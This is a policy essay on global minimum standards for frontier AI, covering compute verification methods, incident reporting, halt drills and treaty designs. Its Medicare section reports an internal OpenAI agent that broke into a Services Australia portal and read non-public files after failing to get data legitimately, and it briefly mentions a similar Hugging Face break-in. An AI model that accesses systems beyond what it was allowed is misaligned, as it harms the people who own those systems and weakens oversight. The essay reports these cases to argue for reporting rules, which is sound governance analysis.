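A site just too small for satellites to find reliably could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, in about a month. It could reach the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten months, and so train a model that both sets of rules are meant to cover.

Inspectors can check declared sites now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits, destructive hardware tests and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

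Even a simple inspection can be deceived. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme replaced smuggled servers with non-working replicas carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and that one man posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company being inspected submit its representatives' names and credentials in advance, and that inspectors verify these on arrival and check that the machines work. Inspectors also need a record of which chips should be there, because export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it still has.

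A cheaper check uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which replies with a signature that only that chip can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of it. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is only weak evidence that a chip is far away, since networks also cause delays. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and think BIS could introduce it within about a year, but it shows only where a chip is, not what it computes.

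Cloud companies could provide some of the missing information because they know how much computing capacity each customer rents. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to identify foreign customers and report certain large training runs, but the Biden administration left office without finalising the rule. The November 2026 rule on remote access also requires customer checks, but its purpose is to keep chips from restricted companies. Auditors could compare a provider's records with the capacity it supplied, a method Avellar and Grunewald class as new but feasible in the near term.

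| Check | What it could reveal | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Missing or fake chips | In use, but expensive |
| Customer checks | Front companies | In use, but mostly before a sale |
| Signal delay | Chips that have left their permitted area | Feasible within about a year |
| Audits of cloud capacity | Customers renting more than they declared | Feasible within about a year |
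| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Reliable above about 10 megawatts |
| Fingerprints of data-centre traffic | Undeclared work at a declared site | Research |

In the last method, from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), an inspector's device would record a hash of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. The operator would later have to show that its declared work produced the same traffic. The method is not designed to find undeclared data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a developer could run forbidden experiments in a secret cluster and then use what it learned in a large, declared training run.

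### The secrecy objection

Developers and governments have good reasons to refuse outside testers and inspectors. A developer's methods may be worth billions to a competitor, and stolen model weights would spread the capability the rules are meant to contain. A government may fear that foreign inspectors would map its data centres for a later attack. The tests can also be dangerous, since a good test on biological weapons contains questions and answers that no one should publish.

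Some testing and inspection can be done without exposing sensitive material. METR did not need the weights to test GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested a version without safeguards through OpenAI's servers, with access to the model's raw reasoning. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators publish their purpose and methods but withhold weapons questions and the techniques they used to defeat safeguards. Inspectors could examine sensitive material on the owner's premises, as Euratom arranged for some nuclear designs. Developers also lose little by disclosing a test's harness, budget and number of attempts, which are among the details a foreign regulator most needs.

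But protecting secrets can compromise independence. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A foreign regulator would have to be even more cautious. A safer arrangement would give the regulator the full report and let the developer remove specified secrets from the public version.

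That solution works only if the developer's home government allows it. American export controls, not a refusal by Anthropic, caused the EU's long wait to test Mythos. This problem is worse for inspections. The methods that would reveal least, such as traffic fingerprints, are still being researched, and the most dependable method available now is to send people into the building. American and Chinese officials would understandably be reluctant to let each other's inspectors in.

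## Which minimum standards could all the blocs keep?

A minimum standard that the United States and China could both keep has to work without inspections of each other's data centres, at least for now. The table uses rough judgement to score six possible standards from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), so a cheap standard gets a 3 for cost. The last column matters most, because a standard that fails when one country stays out gives that country a veto.

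| Standard | Shared interest | Cost to the leading developers | Verifiability | If one power stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious cross-border incidents | 3: every government wants a warning | 3: staff time and some embarrassment | 2: victims discover some incidents but not all | 2: members still warn each other but hear nothing about the outsider's models |
| Ability to halt a model | 3: leaders on all sides endorse human control | 3: most can already do it on their own servers | 2: drills work for declared systems | 2: members can stop their own models but not the outsider's |
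| Evaluation before release and major internal use | 2: agreement on the dangers but not on thresholds | 2: delay and specialist staff | 2: others can repeat some tests, but internal models are easy to hide | 2: members learn only about their own models |
| Security for weights | 3: no developer wants thieves to get its models | 2: strict security slows research | 1: showing defences to foreigners weakens them | 2: thieves can turn to the outsider's models |
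| Ban on releasing weights above a capability threshold | 1: Chinese developers and many importers rely on open weights | 1: small for closed developers but severe for open ones | 3: everyone can see a publication | 1: one release supplies the world |
| Cap on training compute | 1: both powers want to lead | 1: it blocks a main route to better models | 2: large sites are hard to hide but small ones are not | 1: the outsider could overtake everyone else |

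### The Medicare break-in

One incident shows how much a duty to report incidents would achieve. On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending in Australia. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

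| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent reads public and non-public files and writes a small test file | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has an internal record of the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email in a daily check | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 89 |
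| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 93 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and the government rated the impact as low.

A 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have required notice by 15 August, 26 days before the email. If Services Australia had reacted as quickly as it did to the email, it would have closed the portal around 20 August instead of 15 September. Anyone else who found the flaw during those extra 26 days could have used it. But the wait would still have been 58 days instead of 84, because OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice what its agent had done.

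A reporting deadline would not shorten those 55 days. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases. A company that didn't search would have nothing to report, so companies required to report incidents should also be required to log and review what their agents do.

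The rule would also have to say when the 72 hours begin. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". If the 72 hours began only once an investigation was complete, a company could wait just as long next time. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to inform people even with partial information. European data protection law already gives companies 72 hours to report a personal data breach after they become aware of it, and lets them supply the details in stages.

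The definition of an incident would have mattered more than the number of hours. Under the American state laws, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, unless the model deceived its developer. Nobody was hurt, so a 72-hour rule with that definition would probably have changed nothing. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished without endorsing its views, proposes a broader list that includes "behaviors outside intended limits". That would cover the Medicare case, but also a coding assistant that deletes the wrong file. A better trigger for a cross-border rule would be an AI agent's unauthorised access to a computer system in another country, even if it did no damage. This would still produce many reports, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about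 incidents involving its agents.

A deadline would also not have made anyone read the email. The inbox attracts hoaxes and staff checked it once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Services Australia then took more than five days after receiving the email to tell the signals intelligence agency, longer than the 72 hours that a rule would have given OpenAI. Each government would need a contact point staffed day and night. Governments agreed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, so this kind of arrangement need not take years.

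In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review and announced a safety regulator, independent model assessments and penalties for companies that fail to report quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It plans to bring a bill to parliament in 2027. The review was more cautious, asking the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that the length of the reporting period is still unclear, but that companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties. That protection is sensible because a company that expects punishment for every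 honest report has a reason not to look for safety problems.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and conceded that they now decide for themselves whether to notify anyone (ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*). Australia can enforce a reporting law against these companies because they want to do business there. Enforcing it against a developer with no Australian customers would be much harder, even though that developer's agents could break into the same portal. This is the main reason to make reporting a global minimum.

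### The other five standards

A duty to be able to halt a model would be easy to meet for developers that run models on their own servers, because they can mostly do so already. Anthropic showed this in June when it disabled Claude Fable 5 for everyone. A regulator could test this ability by choosing a running agent without warning and timing how long the developer takes to stop it and cancel its passwords. The test would reveal little about whether the developer could stop an agent that had copied itself elsewhere, and no developer can stop other people from running weights they have downloaded. Importing countries will also want to know who may order a halt, which the minimum standard could leave to national law.

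Evaluation requires more of governments. GCSP calls testing before release the strongest point of agreement among the major powers. Its American example is the June executive order, which sets a voluntary access period of up to 30 days. The order rejects mandatory licensing, so Washington might accept a duty to test models and share the results, but would probably refuse to require approval before release. China could keep its own approval process as well. The testing duty should also cover major internal use, because the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins each happened during an internal evaluation.

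Securing model weights is in every developer's interest, but good security is expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2024 paper by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, cites a five-level security scale from the American research organisation RAND. No company had then reached the third level, which should probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a capable state. Governments could all promise to require that level while continuing to spy on each other. Compliance would be hard to prove, because an inspector who understands a company's defences also knows how to defeat them. Each country would probably have to inspect its own developers, and the others would have to judge those inspections by how often models leaked.

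A ban on releasing model weights would barely affect the leading American developers, since they already keep their best models private. Chinese developers would lose one of their main ways of attracting users abroad, so Beijing could reasonably see the ban as protection for American companies. It would be easier for Beijing to accept a delay of several months that applied only to models that could help make a biological weapon, because a pathogen would threaten China as much as any other country. China would still need to participate from the start.

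### A narrow agreement

The article republished by GCSP proposes combining some of the less demanding standards. Governments would agree on four shared dangers, test the most advanced models before release and require notice of incidents within about 72 hours. These rules would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP whose capabilities are also well beyond the previous state of the art. The article argues that states rarely begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology, and that in aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance they started with practical measures and built on them. A narrow agreement would also let the United States and China continue to compete over chips and markets.

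This is the most realistic of the rival designs, but its list of dangers and its trigger need work. Governments that disagree about free speech would also disagree about what counts as large-scale persuasion, one of the four dangers, so starting with the other three would be safer. The trigger is too narrow because very few models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and a model trained with less compute that only matched an existing dangerous one would not count as beyond the state of the art.

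GCSP also overstates how much governments have accepted. Its evidence mixes binding laws with a Chinese laboratory's voluntary framework, Chinese guidance and an American bill that is still a discussion draft. These texts show that officials and researchers have similar concerns, but Beijing and Washington would still have to turn those concerns into legal duties.

### A halt enforced through chips

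Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think only a halt would be enough. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, possibly for decades. They report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, far above the risks that governments accept from nuclear plants. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, so they want governments to stop development well before models become dangerous.

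The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* adds a limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model. These limits are very low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models.

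Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to a monitored site. At 16 bits and 40% efficiency, 16 chips deliver:

16 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (6.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 5 years

A group with 16 chips, just few enough to escape monitoring, would therefore need five years to break the main ban. But better algorithms would soon remove this safety margin. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then after three years the same chips could train a model in about ten weeks that matches one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today. This is why the draft also restricts research into more efficient methods, although Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea.

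They also acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over researchers and data centres. They answer the last point by arguing that without a treaty, ten people or fewer might control a superhuman system. This is a serious argument, but it persuades only those who expect such a system fairly soon.

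Enforcement is a weaker part of the plan. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would approve short-notice inspections and act unanimously, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies, and the draft permits sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on projects to build superintelligence. The threat of attack might deter a small state, but between two nuclear powers it would be either not credible or extremely dangerous.

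The draft's supporters also have to explain what happens if some countries refuse to join. In a post on LessWrong, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition can succeed without them if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A few companies dominate each stage of production, so outsiders could not easily replace chips that wore out or became obsolete. Members would also have to stop their citizens from funding, teaching or hosting banned research anywhere. They would get supervised access to the coalition's computing power, while non-members would face import bans and possibly sabotage.

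This argument is convincing for most of the world, because a country with few chips and no way to make them can't train a frontier model. But it assumes China is already in the coalition, so it doesn't help if China refuses to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that outsiders could attract skilled researchers and find methods that need fewer chips, and that no pause can remove the risk entirely unless it covers the whole world. It also cites North Korea as an example of how the world can respond when a country defies a treaty. Sanctions hurt North Korea badly, but it still has nuclear weapons, which makes it a poor precedent for a treaty that must not fail even once.

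The cap therefore can't be part of a minimum that all the blocs would accept now. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not yet exist and propose building up to the treaty in stages. Early steps include a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, secure channels between officials, and advance notice of major training runs. A supporter of the narrow agreement could accept all three, but the two sides disagree about where the process should end and how much time is left.

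### Chips in exchange for rules

Belfield proposes using access to chips to reward good regulation. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safeguards, check whether national regulators applied them, and help spread the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would let only states with certified rules import the most advanced chips. The agreement resembles the proposal to certify whole jurisdictions, but it controls a small number of expensive chips and doesn't require customs officers to guess which goods contain AI.

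AI chips are well suited to a shared minimum standard. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. An agreement would begin with a unique ID for every advanced chip and a register of owners, then add random audits and, later, security features on the chips. A state that hid a data centre would risk losing its supply of chips.

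The hardest question is whether Washington would sell its best chips to a China that had earned certification. Access to those chips would make the agreement valuable to Beijing, which would otherwise see it as another embargo. Washington's extension of its controls to rented chips in November 2026 suggests it would refuse. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project, which would make it harder to convince China that the certifying agency was neutral.

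Better Chinese chips or cheaper training would weaken this leverage, just as they would weaken export controls. Belfield accepts the point about cheaper training and expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. Governments could not wait that long for a rule on incidents.

### One institution, several or none

Proposals for an agency assume that one central body would work better than several. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) finds good arguments on both sides in the history of other treaties. A single institution has more influence over governments, and poorer countries can attend its meetings more cheaply than those of ten separate bodies. It can also prevent policies from contradicting each other. The treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse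 gases and so created a problem for climate policy.

But large institutions are slow. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. A central body must also choose between strict rules and wide membership, and if it fails, it can block better efforts for years. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed institution could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". An AI treaty that locked in a poor definition of an incident would be a small example, because companies could comply while telling governments very little.

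Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for overlapping institutions with different members. Small groups can act quickly where the rest disagree, universal bodies can help countries without AI expertise, and progress does not have to wait for a treaty. This is close to what already exists. The American and Chinese governments have an incident channel, the testing institutes are developing common methods, and the United Nations brings in countries that import AI.

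The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that overlapping bodies leave gaps, contradict each other, and let a dissatisfied government turn to whichever is most convenient. It cites cyberspace as a warning of how badly discord among major powers can split such a system. Notices could also be delayed. In the Medicare case, one government with a single affected website took nine days to pass the news from a public inbox to its prime minister's office. Several international bodies would probably do worse unless one of them was clearly responsible for receiving and forwarding notices.

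A small central office could do that job without becoming a world regulator. It would keep the definition of an incident, the reporting form and the list of national contacts, and leave testing and enforcement to others. Cihon and colleagues recommend regular renegotiation, expiry dates and the option of adding new parts later, which would make a mistake in the first version easier to correct.

Others would rather stop trying to build global rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that global coherence may never arrive and that the important decisions will be made where people use AI. Banks use it to judge loans and hospitals use it to diagnose patients, and the best rules will depend on local conditions. But the article deals only with the adoption of AI, not with infrastructure such as chips and data centres,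 so it leaves out most of what a global minimum would cover. An Australian health regulator can choose which tools Australian hospitals may use, but it had no control over an internal agent that OpenAI was testing and that no Australian had bought.

### Fitting the minimum into regional law

A regional law can include a global minimum and keep its own stricter rules. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a single framework with technical annexes, including a common evaluation framework, minimum standards for documentation and disclosure, and templates for mutual recognition. Countries would keep their own regulatory systems. The UN Dialogue can't negotiate binding rules, so governments would have to adopt the minimum elsewhere or write matching provisions into their own laws.

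A simple common text could require developers to give notice within 72 hours and let each region set a shorter deadline. The table shows how this would apply if the duty covered unauthorised access to foreign systems.

| Jurisdiction | What it could keep | What it would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Code's two-day deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Shorten longer deadlines for covered incidents, include break-ins without serious damage, and bind companies that have not signed the Code |
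| California | The 24-hour deadline when life is at imminent risk | Cut the 15-day deadline to 72 hours for these incidents and drop the requirement of injury |
| New York and Illinois | Their 72-hour deadline | Drop the requirement of injury |
| China | The one-hour and four-hour deadlines for network operators | Add a duty on developers whose models enter foreign systems |

Some existing laws could prevent a developer from complying with the minimum standard. Since 2021, Chinese rules have barred people from giving details of undisclosed software flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese developer might violate these rules by telling a foreign hospital how the developer's AI agent had broken into the hospital's systems. American export controls could delay foreign testers, as they did with Mythos. For the minimum standard to work, each government would have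 to exempt notices and agreed tests from such laws.

In the United States, the federal government would have to make the commitment, because states can't sign treaties. Congress could then write the minimum into national law, but if the same law displaced stricter state rules, the minimum would also become the maximum. In the agreement, the parties could promise not to use the minimum as a reason to weaken existing protections. That promise would not bind Congress in practice, but opponents of a weaker law could cite it.

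### Why a government would leave

A government that dislikes a standard can cheat or leave openly. Suppose that cheating brings a gain G, that others discover it with probability p, and that discovery costs the cheater L in sanctions and lost cooperation. If it cares only about these effects, it will comply when:

p × L > G

A bloc gains little from hiding an incident, because concealment mostly saves it embarrassment. Secretly breaking a compute cap could give it a lasting military and economic lead. If inspectors had an 80% chance of finding a secret cluster, the penalty would have to exceed 1.25 times the gain to deter cheating. With a 15% chance, it would have to be nearly seven times the gain. No plausible sanction against the United States or China comes close to that if their leaders believe that the first country to build superhuman AI will dominate the other.

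A government may be tempted to leave openly if it thinks its rival is cheating, even if the rival is not. It may also leave if the other side uses safety reports to justify trade penalties, or if new rules on speech or privacy keep being added to a list that was meant to be short. A change of leader can be enough. Cihon and colleagues recall that negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, but American membership still proved temporary.

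Exit terms can give the remaining members time to respond. The NPT requires three months' notice, while MIRI's proposal would require 12 and oblige the departing state to help ensure that it could not build superintelligence afterwards. A government that left to win a race would be unlikely to cooperate. A simpler agreement could require only that a departing government report every incident its developers discover before its exit takes effect. The remaining members could stop sending it their own warnings once it has left.
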